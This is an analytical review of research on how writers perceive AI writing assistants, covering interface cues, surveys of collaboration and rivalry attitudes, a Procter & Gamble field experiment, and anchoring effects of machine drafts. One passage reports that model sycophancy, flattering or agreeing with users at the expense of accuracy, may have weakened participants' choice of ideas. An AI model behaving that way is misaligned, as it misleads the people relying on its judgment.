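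Several participants called the assistant a partner, and one explained that its suggestions came without her having to ask "since it's a partner". But the software had already shown them the word, in examples with names such as "Evidence Partner". Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell how much of this impression came from the unprompted suggestions and how much from the label. The helpfulness ratings were high (8.11 out of 10), but they came from people who already used AI for writing daily or weekly. Three of the 16 participants worried that an always-available button for having the AI write the text would encourage overreliance, and one of them thought people would end up "always" clicking it.

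### Visible typing

Chat products usually show a reply gradually, partly because the model generates text piece by piece and showing each piece as it arrives shortens the wait. The result looks like typing, so a writer may infer that something is composing the sentence as she watches.

In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025) tested the effect of speed by varying how the same texts, most of them originally from GPT-4, appeared on screen. Their 297 participants read the opening of a story or a business document, clicked a button, and watched a continuation appear. It appeared at 160 words a minute (slightly faster than human typing), 600 (slightly faster than most people read), or 6,000 (almost at once), or its letters appeared backwards from the last one or in random order. The researchers matched texts to speeds at random.

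On a scale from −2 to 2, participants rated the slow and medium versions 0.75 and 0.78 for seeming human, and the fast version 0.53. One participant said that slow text gave an "illusion that the computer is using more power", and another said that it felt collaborative because someone seemed to be typing. Participants also rated the writing highest in quality at medium speed, although the speed did not affect the words.

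Trust changed less. The slow, medium and fast versions scored 0.81, 0.85 and 0.71 for trustworthiness, differences small enough to be chance. Only the backwards and random versions scored clearly lower, probably because they were unpleasant to read and looked broken. So a typing speed that makes an assistant seem more human does not necessarily make people trust it more. The participants only imagined being the writer and couldn't edit anything, so the experiment did not measure how much of the text they would have kept.

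### A second cursor in the document

For *It Felt a Bit Eerie*, Michael Yin and colleagues gave an AI editor a moving cursor, like the one writers see when a colleague edits a shared online document, and compared it with two plainer versions. All three used GPT-4o and could suggest replacement wording or comment in the margin.

The first version of the assistant gave the writer a batch of suggestions when she pressed a button. The second showed suggestions one at a time while she was still writing. The third also made suggestions while she wrote, but it had a visible cursor that moved to the relevant text, highlighted the words, and typed its suggestion character by character. Between suggestions, the cursor drifted forward, jumped and fidgeted. The researchers had watched eight colleagues edit an essay and wrote rules to imitate their cursor movements.

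Each of the 48 participants used one of the three versions, with 16 people per version, and spent up to about 25 minutes writing an opinion piece about smartphones. They then filled in questionnaires about the assistant, wrote a paragraph with each of the other two versions, and compared all three in interviews.

In the interviews, participants generally said that suggestions felt more human when they appeared during writing than when they were requested, and that the assistant's cursor made the editor seem more human still. One said it "definitely felt more like a collaborator" with the cursor. The cursor also gave participants a sense of what the assistant was doing. One could tell where it was "reviewing stuff" and carried on writing elsewhere. Another remarked that the assistant was reading the whole text, then realised that the version without a cursor must have been doing the same.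 He was right, because the model received the entire text at once. The cursor's drifting and fidgeting came from simple rules with some randomness, so it showed less about the assistant's activity than participants thought.

The same cursor made some people uneasy. "I feel like somebody was watching me", one said. Another felt that something was chasing his cursor and that he had to type faster. A third stopped in the middle of a sentence to see what the assistant would do. They reacted as if someone else were present, which isn't obviously good for writing. A writer who hesitates to put down a rough thought because the assistant might comment on it loses some of the benefit of a first draft. The cursor had little effect on others, including one participant who soon stopped noticing it.

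Apparent effort could also make suggestions more welcome. One participant was more receptive to edits that the assistant seemed to have worked on, and said that effortless ones made her "a bit like angry". This reaction raises a concern about overreliance, because the typing that suggested effort was an animation and didn't indicate whether an edit was good.

The questionnaire scores did not follow the same order as the interviews:

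| Average score | On request | While writing | While writing, with cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner rating, total | 76.3 | 64.7 | 77.4 |
| Competence and dependability | 44.4 | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| Humanlike communication | 19.5 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| Flexibility | 12.4 | 10.2 | 12.0 |
| General rating as a social agent | −4.4 | −12.1 | 1.9 |

The version in the middle scored lowest on every measure, including humanlike communication. The researchers propose that unprompted suggestions led people to expect a humanlike partner, and that the assistant disappointed them unless the cursor made its actions easier to follow. They conclude that designers should make an assistant either fully humanlike or fully machinelike.

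The groups of 16 are small, so the 11.6-point gap between the first two versions has a margin of error of roughly 9 or 10 points either way. The researchers ran 15 statistical tests and report no correction for running that many. Two results fell below the usual 5% threshold, both in comparisons of the first and second versions. A standard correction for 15 tests would lower the threshold to about 0.3%, which neither result meets, although that correction is strict when the scores overlap as much as these do. Besides timing, the two versions also differed in how they delivered suggestions, one in batches and the other one at a time.

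The study's procedure may also be enough to explain why the interviews and the scores conflict. When participants filled in the questionnaires, they had used only one version, so they couldn't compare it with the others. By the time of the interviews they had tried several, and the researchers asked them about humanlikeness. A person can find a pop-up comment more human than a button and still rate the assistant that produced it as a poor communicator.

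Participants also generally said they wanted to use this assistant as a tool, and that a tool didn't need to seem human. One found it easy to ignore because "there was nobody else's emotion to consider". The editor thus had a social presence for people who still thought of it as software, much as Nass and his colleagues would have predicted. The researchers did not report how many suggestions people accepted in each version, so it is unclear whether the cursor changed how much they relied on the assistant.

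### Names and personalities

A name and a consistent manner give the writer someone to attribute the suggestions to. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested these cues in a second experiment with 2,400 people, 400 each from the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. They again used everyday conversations with GPT-4o and grouped the cues into two bundles.

The first bundle covered presentation. The humanlike version had a human emoji, a name (Alex, or a local equivalent), informal language, and replies that varied in speed and length. The machinelike version had a robot emoji and answered quickly in a neutral, even style. The second bundle covered social behaviour. One version showed warmth and empathy, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the other stuck to facts and the task. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the four combinations.

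On a five-point scale, the humanlike presentation alone raised ratings of humanlikeness by 0.20 points over the most machinelike version, and the sociable behaviour alone raised them by 0.18. Combining the two raised ratings by 0.39, about the sum of the separate effects. Ratings of the chatbot's intelligence and competence did not clearly change. The experiment can't show what the name contributed, because the name came with the emoji, slang and delays.

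People also sent more messages to the most humanlike chatbot than to the most machinelike one, though the effect was small (0.25 standard deviations). The humanlike chatbot also wrote more, although nobody had instructed it to, so people may have sent some of the extra messages because they had more text to respond to.

The researchers measured trust as behaviour with an investment game. Each participant received 100 points and could send some to the AI and keep the rest. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the AI decided how many to return, so participants gained only if they got back more than they had sent. People sent almost the same amount to the most humanlike and the most machinelike chatbots. The difference was 0.002 standard deviations, and further tests ruled out any effect larger than 0.2. Self-reported trust did not rise overall either.

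The game is an odd way to measure trust in a writing assistant. The researchers told participants that the AI wanted to maximise its own points, so the game tested whether people expected it to be generous. Writers need to know whether an assistant gets facts such as dates right, so the questions about trust, one of which asked whether the chatbot's information was correct, are more relevant.

Results also differed between countries. Brazilian participants reported more trust in the humanlike chatbot, wrote longer messages, and were more inclined to see it as a friend. Japanese participants reported less trust when the chatbot had the humanlike presentation without the sociable behaviour. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues take this as evidence that the effects of humanlike design depend on culture. They may be right, but each country had only about 100 people per version, too few to detect small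 effects. The researchers also estimated three effects on six outcomes in six countries, or 108 in all, and about five of those would look significant by chance alone. They call the country results exploratory. The whole sample provides much firmer evidence that these cues made a chatbot seem more human but did not make people trust it more.

*From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) reports that people trusted automation more after a session with a chatbot that had a personality than before, and attributes part of the increase to anthropomorphism. The increase is weaker evidence for an effect of personality than it seems, because people may come to trust any chatbot that works reasonably well once they have used it. In the five-day experiment on memory, ratings of competence rose with or without personalisation.

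### How companies describe their assistants

A product's description can suggest a role before the writer has typed anything. Researchers from Google DeepMind and Cornell University, for instance, call the assistants in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* "thought partners". Companies have a commercial reason to prefer such terms. In the ten-country experiment, 76.2% of participants said they would like an AI system even more humanlike than the one they had just used.

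Descriptions seem to affect what people think an assistant is. *It Felt a Bit Eerie* cites 2025 work by Chen and colleagues in which portraying language models as machines, tools or companions changed the mental capacities people attributed to them. Descriptions have less effect on trust. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie (2024) gave 954 people either humanlike or plainly technical descriptions of fictional AI products and asked whether they would trust them. Overall, the humanlike wording made no difference. The kind of product mattered more, in combination with the kind of human trait in the description. However, participants were judging products they had never used. A writer who sees the word "collaborator" every day in software that improves her drafts might respond differently.

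## Tool, collaborator or rival: how writers describe the assistant

Writers who use the same assistant for the same tasks can disagree about whether it is a tool or a collaborator. In *GhostWriter*, Yeh, Ramos and colleagues (2024) asked 18 employees of a large technology company, mostly content designers, user researchers and communications managers, how they saw the AI. Each had just spent two one-hour sessions with an experimental editor that ran mainly on GPT-4 and tried to learn the user's writing style. They polished a travel article about Seattle in the first session and wrote a short story in the second. Eight saw the AI as a tool, six saw it as a collaborator, and four saw it as both. Three thought it could also be an adviser, for instance by pointing out plot holes.

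Everyone had the same software, so its features can't explain why people described it differently. The way they used it doesn't obviously explain the difference either. Participants wrote 134 prompts about passages they had selected, and only 3 asked for suggestions or criticism. Most of the others were orders, such as to expand a passage or rewrite it for younger readers. Ten people called the AI a collaborator at least part of the time, so most of them must have been giving orders to something they considered a collaborator.

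### What writers mean by "collaborator"

Many writers associate the word "collaborator" with back-and-forth. One GhostWriter participant who called the AI a tool said it would "become more of a collaborator" if they began working together on the participant's own text. Another thought "collaborator" was too strong because the AI didn't seem to understand the ideas, and preferred "sounding board".

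A long conversation with the assistant doesn't always lead to much revision, though. In *Writing With Machines and Peers*, Zhu, Wang and Searsmith (2025) followed ten graduate students who wrote a 3,500-word paper during an eight-week course. The students got feedback from an AI reviewer, which one student said ran on GPT-4o, and then from classmates. One student, Morgan, made large changes after her first three sessions with the AI, although she sent it only two messages across all three. In her fourth session she sent 12, mostly asking it to simplify its advice or name one thing that would raise her score, but she made no substantive changes afterward.

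Writers also say "collaborator" when the assistant offers ideas they hadn't thought of. Gero, Long and Chilton (2023), in *Social Dynamics of AI Support in Creative Writing*, interviewed a novelist who asked her assistant to finish a scene. She was "floored" when it introduced a new character and gave him two stanzas of a song. For other writers, a collaborator is a second reader. A GhostWriter participant compared the AI to a colleague who looks over a presentation. One of Zhu and colleagues' students valued the AI for perspectives that made him reconsider his draft, but stressed that it wasn't doing the work for him.

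None of these uses requires the writer to think the assistant has intentions or feelings. The word often describes what the assistant contributes, so it is weak evidence of anthropomorphism. Some people's descriptions do sound more personal. In the same class, some students saw the AI as a practical tool for grammar and marking criteria, while others saw it as emotional support. One said using it "felt safe and reassuring" because she could ask the same question again without being judged.

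### A computer's help and a person's help

Between March and August 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Gero and colleagues interviewed 20 creative writers about when they would turn to a computer and when to a friend or mentor. Six of the writers used Sudowrite, a commercial program for writing fiction. The others mostly answered questions about imaginary programs that could help as well as a peer, so their answers reflect expectations more than experience.

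Writers were drawn to the computer mainly because they could ask it for help without burdening or owing anyone. They worried about taking up their friends' time, and one said she was uncomfortable asking for feedback unless she could return the favour. A program is available in the middle of the night, even for trivial questions. Some writers also expected to feel less exposed. One thought she would not be self-conscious with a computer because she had no relationship with it to protect. She saw it as an advantage that using one "almost feels like me being in conversation with myself", which is close to the opposite of working with a collaborator.

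Writers found people better than the assistant at offering a particular person's perspective. One writer sent stories about girlhood to a friend who wrote about girlhood, and sent others to her brother when she wanted to know how they would read to another Indian person. Another had learned that he was probably on the right track if a certain reader disliked something. Writers can use such opinions because they know the reader's background and tastes. Several doubted that a program trained on everybody's writing could offer such a perspective, and one worried that its "universal" reader would really be a straight white man.

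Writers also gave more weight to people who knew what the writer was trying to do. One said she would be "so angry" if a computer called a passage boring, since a book may be plotless on purpose. But another thought a program's lack of creative vision would make it easier to stick to her own. None of the 20 writers wanted a helper, human or machine, to lead the work, and when they imagined a collaborator, it was a junior one.

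The role writers would give an assistant depended on the stage of writing. They mostly went to people for feedback. None of them asked other people for help getting sentences onto the page, but several liked the idea of using a program for this, which would give the assistant a job no human collaborator had done for them. Writers disagreed about which stages they had to do themselves. One poet said that letting a computer write an ending would "feel like cheating". A science fiction novelist regarded the storyline as the human part and was happy to have help when she got stuck, but another novelist said that getting past writer's block was what made him feel like a writer.

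The graduate students divided the work similarly. They used the AI to check their drafts against the marking criteria and relied on classmates for ideas and knowledge of the field. Some recommended asking the AI before asking people. Eight of the ten discussed trust, and most of them trusted the AI only in part or under certain conditions, such as being able to check its answers. These reflections may not show that their trust was calibrated, because they wrote them as coursework for a class meant to teach critical use of AI and knew what kind of answer was expected.

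Gero and colleagues' Sudowrite users were more positive about a computer's creative potential than the writers who had only imagined using one. Experience seems to make writers more willing to credit the assistant with ideas, although the users may have been more positive from the start, since people who expect little from a program are unlikely to pay a monthly subscription for it. Heavy users still set limits. In *Preserving Writer Values in AI Writing Assistance Tools*, Guo, Wang and Heer interviewed eight creative writers who use AI extensively. These writers decided when to use it by asking whether the work would express them authentically and whether they would enjoy doing it themselves.

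Personality may also affect what writers want from an assistant. Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Tools or Empowering Friends?*, sorted 24 writers into four personality types and asked them to design an ideal AI writing companion. The types wanted different features. However, the writers worked in same-type groups of three, so the evidence for each type comes from only two discussions, in which participants may have persuaded each other to agree.

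### Writers who compete with the assistant

A comedy writer interviewed by Gero and colleagues imagined giving the computer the start of a scene to finish. If it wrote what she had written, she would know she had to do better, because comedy depends on surprise. This use treats the computer as neither a tool nor a partner.

In 2025, researchers at New York University interviewed 25 experienced writers and named this attitude "AI rivalry". NYU Tandon's *Rivalry and Collaboration Attitudes* (2026) describes rivals as looking for AI's weaknesses, such as writing that depends on knowing a particular community, and working to be better in those areas rather than simply avoiding AI. The same team then surveyed a much larger group to find out how rivalry and collaboration relate to people's work.

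Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld (2026), in *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*, analysed survey answers from 403 people in writing jobs, recruited through the online research platform Prolific. The respondents worked in marketing, publishing, education and many other fields, and used their usual AI products, so the results aren't specific to any one model. Because the researchers deliberately recruited people with both good and bad opinions of AI, the survey can't show how common each attitude is among writers in general.

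Respondents rated each statement on a seven-point scale. Three statements measured collaboration, including "To achieve positive results in work, I must collaborate with Generative AI." Six measured rivalry, including "I consider Generative AI to be a rival at work." Three of the rivalry statements were adapted from a scale for rivalry between people, and the other three were based on the earlier interviews. The average rating was 4.90 for collaboration and 3.81 for rivalry.

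The collaboration statement is an odd measure of perceived role. A writer could agree with "I must collaborate" because her employer insists on AI or because she can't meet her deadlines without it. Her agreement may reflect dependence on the assistant as much as a view of it as a partner.

The outcomes were also self-reported. Writers rated their productivity, their job satisfaction and how much they had reshaped their jobs, for example by changing their tasks or working relationships. For "skill maintenance", they reported whether they now put more or less effort into developing 21 skills than before they used generative AI. The researchers asked about effort because people are poor judges of their own decline. That is sensible, but it means the survey didn't test whether anyone's writing had got better or worse.

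Varanasi and colleagues first estimated the link between each attitude and each outcome, holding the other attitude, age, sex and education constant. Writers who scored one standard deviation higher on collaboration reported productivity 0.31 standard deviations higher and satisfaction 0.19 higher. Rivalry had no clear link with either. It did have a clear link with effort on skills (0.23), but collaboration's link with effort (0.08) was small enough to be chance.

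The link between seeing AI as a collaborator and putting effort into one's skills is slightly positive overall, exactly zero for writing skills, and clearly positive for cognitive skills such as critical thinking (0.13). These figures don't support the paper's abstract, which describes collaboration as coming "at the cost of long-term skill deterioration", or NYU Tandon's announcement, which says that collaborators invested less in their skills. If either were right, the link should be negative. Writers who saw AI as a collaborator only lacked the extra effort that went with seeing it as a rival.

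### High rivalry and high collaboration together

A writer can hold both attitudes, so the researchers also modelled them jointly, with this equation:

outcome = b₀ + b₁R + b₂C + b₃R² + b₄RC + b₅C²

R and C are the writer's rivalry and collaboration scores, measured from the sample average. The squared terms allow for curved relationships, so an extra point of collaboration can matter more for someone who already scores high. The term b₄RC captures whether the link between one attitude and the outcome depends on the level of the other. If b₄ is positive, writers who score above average on both tend to have better outcomes than the two separate links would predict when added together.

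The paper reports the slope when the rivalry and collaboration scores rise together (b₁ + b₂) and the slope when rivalry rises and collaboration falls by the same amount (b₁ − b₂). For productivity, these slopes are 0.24 and −0.18. Solving for b₁ and b₂ gives about 0.03 for rivalry and 0.21 for collaboration, so nearly all of the slope when both scores rise comes from collaboration. For effort on skills, the slopes are 0.27 and 0.18, which gives about 0.22 for rivalry and 0.05 for collaboration.

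In these results, holding both attitudes has no benefit beyond their separate links to the outcomes. The interaction coefficient, b₄, could easily be zero for productivity and effort on skills. For reshaping the job it is negative, so writers who hold both attitudes reshape their jobs slightly less than the two separate links would predict. Writers who score high on both do well on more outcomes because each attitude is linked to its own set of outcomes.

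To make the pattern easier to see, Varanasi and colleagues clustered the writers into four groups. Three groups fit the data slightly better, but they kept four to match their theory. The table shows how many points higher each group scored than the writers who were low on both attitudes.

| Group | Writers | Productivity | Satisfaction | Effort on skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low on both | 65 | Baseline | Baseline | Baseline |
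| High rivalry only | 84 | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| High collaboration only | 108 | +0.75 | +0.44 | No clear difference |
| High on both | 146 | +0.46 | No clear difference | +0.49 |

Writers who strongly saw AI as both a collaborator and a rival had the widest range of good results, and they reshaped their working relationships the most. Those who saw AI only as a collaborator reported being more productive and were more satisfied. The four groups did not clearly differ in writing skills, which weakens the case that writers need to see AI as a rival to keep practising their craft.

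The written comments show more clearly how reliance might affect skill. Some writers had stopped working on their weakest skills because AI could handle them, and one business writer had "spent less time learning new skills" for the same reason. Others had taken up new skills, including how to hide that AI had written something. Writers who saw AI as a collaborator and those who saw it as a rival often worked on the same high-level skills, such as storytelling. The first group wanted to get more out of the AI, and the second wanted to beat it or the people who used it.

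### Why a single survey can't show cause

The survey's link between seeing AI as a collaborator and being more productive could have several explanations. Seeing AI as a collaborator may make writers more productive, or writers who get a lot done with AI may come to call it a collaborator because it has helped them. Something else may also produce both. Writers in the two high-collaboration groups thought AI was more capable and more often had employers who encouraged its use. They were also more likely to be technical or business writers, while poets and authors were concentrated in the pure rival group. The researchers report that adding role and industry to the analysis made no meaningful difference, but their models did not control for how capable the writers thought AI was.

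Another possible cause is that some people agree with most statements in a questionnaire. They would score high on collaboration, on rivalry, and on nearly every question about reshaping their jobs, just as the largest group did. Rivalry was also associated with both taking on more at work and avoiding more, which hints at this habit. But habitual agreement should also have linked rivalry to productivity and satisfaction, and it didn't, so the habit may inflate some of the results but can't account for all of them.

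Varanasi and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't support causal claims. Following the same writers for a year could show whether the attitude or the change in work came first, but a third factor, such as a better model, could still have caused both.

### The case that "partner" is accurate

The word "partner" might reasonably describe what a good assistant does. The best evidence is *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, published in *Organization Science* in 2026. Between May and July 2024, 791 employees each spent a day developing proposals for real problems in their own business units, such as new products or packaging. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Every pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Participants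 with AI also had an hour of training and a list of recommended prompts.

Expert evaluators scored the quality of each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing how it had been produced. Participants rated their emotions before and after the task. The table compares each group with people who worked alone without AI. All figures except length are in standard deviations.

| Group | Quality | Positive emotions | Negative emotions | Extra words |
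|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair without AI | +0.24 | +0.27 | +0.14 | 30 |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | +0.46 | −0.23 | 505 |
| Pair with AI | +0.39 | +0.64 | −0.24 | 544 |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. AI also supplied expertise that people usually get from a colleague in another department. Research staff working alone without AI leaned towards technical proposals and commercial staff towards market-focused ones, but with AI this difference disappeared. GPT-4 was a teammate for this task, if a teammate is someone who improves the work, adds missing expertise and makes the day more pleasant.

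A very good tool could also meet that standard. The researchers compared working with AI to working without it, but did not vary whether people regarded it as a tool or a teammate. The results show that AI can replace some of what a colleague contributes, but not that thinking of it as a colleague adds anything. Proposals by people working alone with AI were also more than twice as long as those by people working alone without it, which may have helped their scores.

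Participants who worked with AI were worse at choosing their best idea than human pairs who worked without it. Participants came up with five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, compared with roughly 37% for groups with AI and 20% for a random pick. The paper suggests that sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, may have weakened people's judgment, whereas a colleague would have objected. It also notes that participants may not have consulted the AI about the choice at all. People with AI still developed better ideas on average, because they had better ones to choose from.

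### Who answers for the result

A human teammate also shares responsibility, which makes practitioners uneasy about calling a model a collaborator. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais (2026), in *To LLM, or Not to LLM*, interviewed 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies about how they decide whether to build a language model into a product or workflow. Participants were comfortable with a model that made suggestions while a person decided, but hesitated when it was supposed to contribute to the reasoning. One user researcher said that when a model begins to seem like a collaborator, people get nervous because it is no longer clear who "owns the outcome". Some teams delayed or dropped systems that worked well technically because nobody could settle who would answer for mistakes.

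The same people found a teammate useful for brainstorming, when the ideas were provisional and a person would make the final judgment, so the role they would accept depended partly on the stakes. They were designing systems for organisations, whereas a writer's position is simpler in one respect, because her name is on the text and readers will blame her for its errors. But a sense of partnership can make even this less clear. One GhostWriter participant felt less like the owner of the finished text than like someone who should "split the by-line" with a partner.

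The disagreement is partly about whether a "partner" must be accountable for the work as well as contribute to it. The Procter & Gamble results are good evidence that an assistant can contribute as a partner would, but no experiment on quality could show that it can be accountable. A writer can accept the assistant as a contributor without considering it accountable, provided that she still checks the work as if it were entirely her own. The practitioners worry that people won't make this distinction. Their interviews show that the worry is common in these companies, but not whether it is correct.

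### Does seeing a partner produce reliance?

A writer who thinks of the assistant as a partner might check its work less, as she would with a colleague she trusts. Or she might both use more of its text and call it a partner because the text keeps being useful. In that case, seeing it as a partner would not cause her to rely on it more.

Evidence from surveys and classrooms slightly favours usefulness as the common cause. In the survey of 403 writers, those who saw AI only as a collaborator handed over the most work in most kinds of task, and both high-collaboration groups rated AI as highly capable. One of Zhu and colleagues' students began the course distrusting AI because it was unreliable about references, but trusted it more after it helped her. Perceptions can also shape use, since some of the writers Gero and colleagues interviewed had firm views about what they would never hand over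 to a computer before they had used an AI assistant. Perception and use could easily reinforce each other.

Even a strong link between seeing the assistant as a partner and relying on it would not show that writers rely on it too much. Many Procter & Gamble employees with AI submitted proposals in which more than three-quarters of the sentences came almost unchanged from the AI. They relied on it heavily, but their proposals were better than those written alone without AI, and they were less likely than people without AI to expect a place in the top 10%. Others kept none of the AI's sentences and used it to brainstorm or test their ideas, which is closer to what many writers mean by a collaborator. A writer who talks everything through with the assistant may use less of its text than one who sees it as a tool for producing paragraphs.

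If seeing the assistant as a collaborator causes overreliance, changing only how the assistant is described to people should change how many of its errors they let through. If useful output causes both the perception and the reliance, a new description should have little effect, but a worse model should make people rely on the assistant less and call it a collaborator less often. Interviews and one-time surveys can't test either prediction, but experiments that randomly assign the description and keep the output the same can test the first.

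## Why editing machine text feels easier than starting alone

A writer stuck on an empty page can ask an assistant for an opening paragraph and have one within seconds. She can then edit it, which many people find easier than starting. That relief doesn't depend on thinking of the assistant as a partner.

### What a machine draft removes and what it adds

In 1981, Linda Flower and John Hayes published a model of writing based on recordings of people thinking aloud as they wrote. The model has three main processes. In planning, the writer finds ideas, organises them and sets goals for the text. In translating, she puts the ideas into words. In reviewing, she evaluates and revises what she has written. These processes keep interrupting each other. A writer may plan two points, start a sentence about one of them, notice that it contradicts the other, and change the plan.

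A machine draft removes almost all of the translating, the work of turning ideas into sentences. How much planning it removes depends on the prompt. Someone who asks for "600 words on why the town should keep its library" leaves the arguments, their order and the tone to the model, while someone who pastes in an outline has already chosen most of them. Some planning also disappears without the writer noticing, because people often work out what they think while trying to put it into words.

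Reviewing a machine draft is harder than reviewing one's own. When a writer rereads her own draft, she knows where she found a figure such as the number of library visits, and which sentence she was unsure about. She doesn't know these things about a machine draft, so she has to work out what each paragraph is for, look up the facts, and decide whether she agrees with the argument. She also has to explain the task to the assistant, which she wouldn't need to do if she wrote alone.

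Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) measured this shift in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* with 285 students, who wrote a 1,000-word story alone one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 the next. The students estimated that drafting took 68.6% less time with the AI and the whole task took 36.2% less, but that editing took longer. Everyone wrote alone first, so practice may account for some of the time saved. A story also contains few facts to check, which makes it easier to review.

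### Recognising, settling and anchoring

Most people find it easier to pick a forgotten name from a list than to recall it. Reacting to a draft is easier than writing one for a similar reason. A writer may see at once that a paragraph is too formal, although she couldn't have described the right tone beforehand. Reacting this way works well for matters of taste but badly for facts, because an invented reference looks much like a real one. A writer who can easily judge whether a paragraph sounds right can therefore become too confident that she has checked it.

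An assistant's draft can also lead a writer to stop looking for a better version sooner. The economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* for taking the first acceptable option instead of looking for a better one. A person drafting alone usually rejects several openings before finding an acceptable one. The assistant's first attempt may already be good enough, so she can stop before thinking of an alternative. That is sensible for an e-mail about parking, but in an essay she may settle for an argument that the model would have given anyone who asked.

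If she does keep working on the draft, she may still stay close to it because of *anchoring*, the tendency to adjust too little from a starting point. In a well-known demonstration from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65, though the number was irrelevant to the question. A machine draft should be a stronger anchor than the wheel because it is about the right subject.

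Satisficing and anchoring need different remedies. Showing a writer three drafts could help if she tends to take the first acceptable one, but it would help less if she anchors on an approach that all three share.

Hosanagar and Ahn suggest anchoring as one reason stories written with AI resembled each other. They scored how close each story was in meaning to the average of the others in its group. The average score was 0.65 for stories written alone and 0.78 when the AI supplied the ideas, outline and text. But the researchers had told students in the second group not to add their own ideas, so their stories would have been alike even without anchoring. The group that was free to contribute throughout is a better test. Its stories scored 0.74, which is consistent with anchoring, but ChatGPT's recognisable style could also have raised the score because the measure picks up style as well as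 meaning.

### Asking without owing a favour

The creative writers whom Gero and colleagues interviewed liked that, when stuck, they could ask a computer for help with little embarrassment and without asking a colleague for a favour. Surveys suggest that many office workers also ask AI for help. In an Adobe survey reported in Tech.co's *Managers, Move Aside. Agentic AI Is Here to Help*, 54% of workers preferred an AI agent for drafting difficult or high-stakes messages, while 23% turned to managers or peers. For easy questions, 68% went to an agent and 4% to their manager. The article also reports that workers were 17 times more likely to ask AI questions they would hesitate to ask leadership. Since 68 divided by 4 is 17, this may be the same result reworded, in which case it is weak evidence about embarrassment.

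FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers* describes a global survey by MyIQ, a company that offers intelligence tests and cognitive training. Among employees who regularly use AI, 74% ask a chatbot questions they would once have asked a colleague, and 59% of workers asked colleagues for second opinions less often than before. If those second opinions used to catch mistakes, the easy start that machine text offers removes one check on the text before the writer has decided how carefully to read it.

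Both surveys come from companies with products to sell, and neither separates embarrassment from convenience. A chatbot answers immediately, while a manager may be in a meeting. There may also be harms that aren't visible in any single request. Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI is my best friend in my work'* describes researchers' concern that trust between colleagues will erode when they no longer need each other's help.

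A communications executive quoted in Business Report's *When AI becomes your favorite coworker* said that Google's Gemini appeals to people as "the colleague with no drama". But an assistant lacks much of what makes someone a colleague, since it never gets tired, wants a favour back or forms an opinion of you. These differences from a person are part of what makes starting with it easier. Making it seem more human could remove this benefit, as it did for the writers who felt that an AI editor's moving cursor was watching them.

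### An example in minutes

Suppose a charity worker has to write a 600-word funding report that includes eight facts, such as dates and attendance figures. When she writes alone, she copies each fact from the charity's records as she goes. When she gives the records to an AI assistant, she then has to check each fact in its draft against them, which takes an assumed three minutes per fact.

| Step | Alone | With assistant, facts checked | With assistant, facts unchecked |
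|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompting | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Drafting | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading the machine draft | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Checking facts | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Revising | 10 | 23 | 23 |
| **Total minutes** | **55** | **60** | **36** |

Using the assistant takes her five minutes longer than writing alone if she checks every fact, and 19 minutes less if she checks none. With six facts instead of eight, she could check them all and finish in 54 minutes, one minute sooner than by writing alone. So whether an assistant saves time can depend on how many facts there are to check and how quickly the writer can check them.

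She may also dread the 30 minutes of drafting and happily exchange them for a longer stretch of reading and correcting. She could then honestly report that the assistant made the job easier, even though the job took longer.

Skipping the checks may only move the work to somebody else. The coaching company BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab use "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks good but lacks substance. According to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions*, 40% of 1,150 full-time US desk workers had received some in the previous month, and each incident took an average of two hours to resolve.

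We can use that figure to make a rough estimate for the charity worker. If each fact in the machine draft has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error among the eight is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. If an error loses somebody two hours, the expected loss is about 40 minutes, more than the 24 minutes of checking. But a worker who skips the checks saves those 24 minutes, while the expected loss falls on a colleague or the funder. If a better model gets only 1% of facts wrong, the expected loss falls to about 9 minutes, and checking every fact takes more time than it saves unless a mistake would be unusually serious.

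People's accounts of how they check AI output are hard to reconcile with the amount of workslop others receive. In Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report*, 86% of the AI users surveyed said they treat AI output as a starting point, not a final answer. Yet 40% of BetterUp's respondents had received workslop within a month. The two surveys asked different people, and a few careless senders could account for many of the complaints. People who review most drafts carefully can also send a bad one when they're busy, and their answers about what they generally do may not reflect those lapses.

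### Own ideas first or AI first

If a first version anchors the writer, it should matter whether she wrote it herself. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Timing Matters* by asking 60 participants to list points supporting a claim, such as that urine can make a jellyfish sting worse. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half had to write at least three ideas of their own first.

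Participants who began alone produced more ideas, and their wording overlapped less with the AI's. They also took more credit for the result and had more confidence in their ability to come up with ideas (creative self-efficacy). They took 711 seconds on average, compared with 575 for the others, but individual times varied so much that the difference could be due to chance, so thinking first seems to have added little time.

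Part of the result came from the procedure itself. Everyone in the group that began alone had three ideas before seeing any of the AI's, while the other group could reach the required minimum of three by copying. The experiment shows that making people think first leaves more of their own thinking in the list, but not that they used the AI better afterwards or had better ideas. Qin and colleagues also told participants not to worry about whether their ideas were factual, so nobody had to spend time checking.

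The researchers attribute the better outcomes to the greater autonomy and ownership that these participants reported. That may be right, but they randomly assigned the order, not the feelings of autonomy and ownership. People may have felt more ownership simply because they could see that more of the list was theirs.

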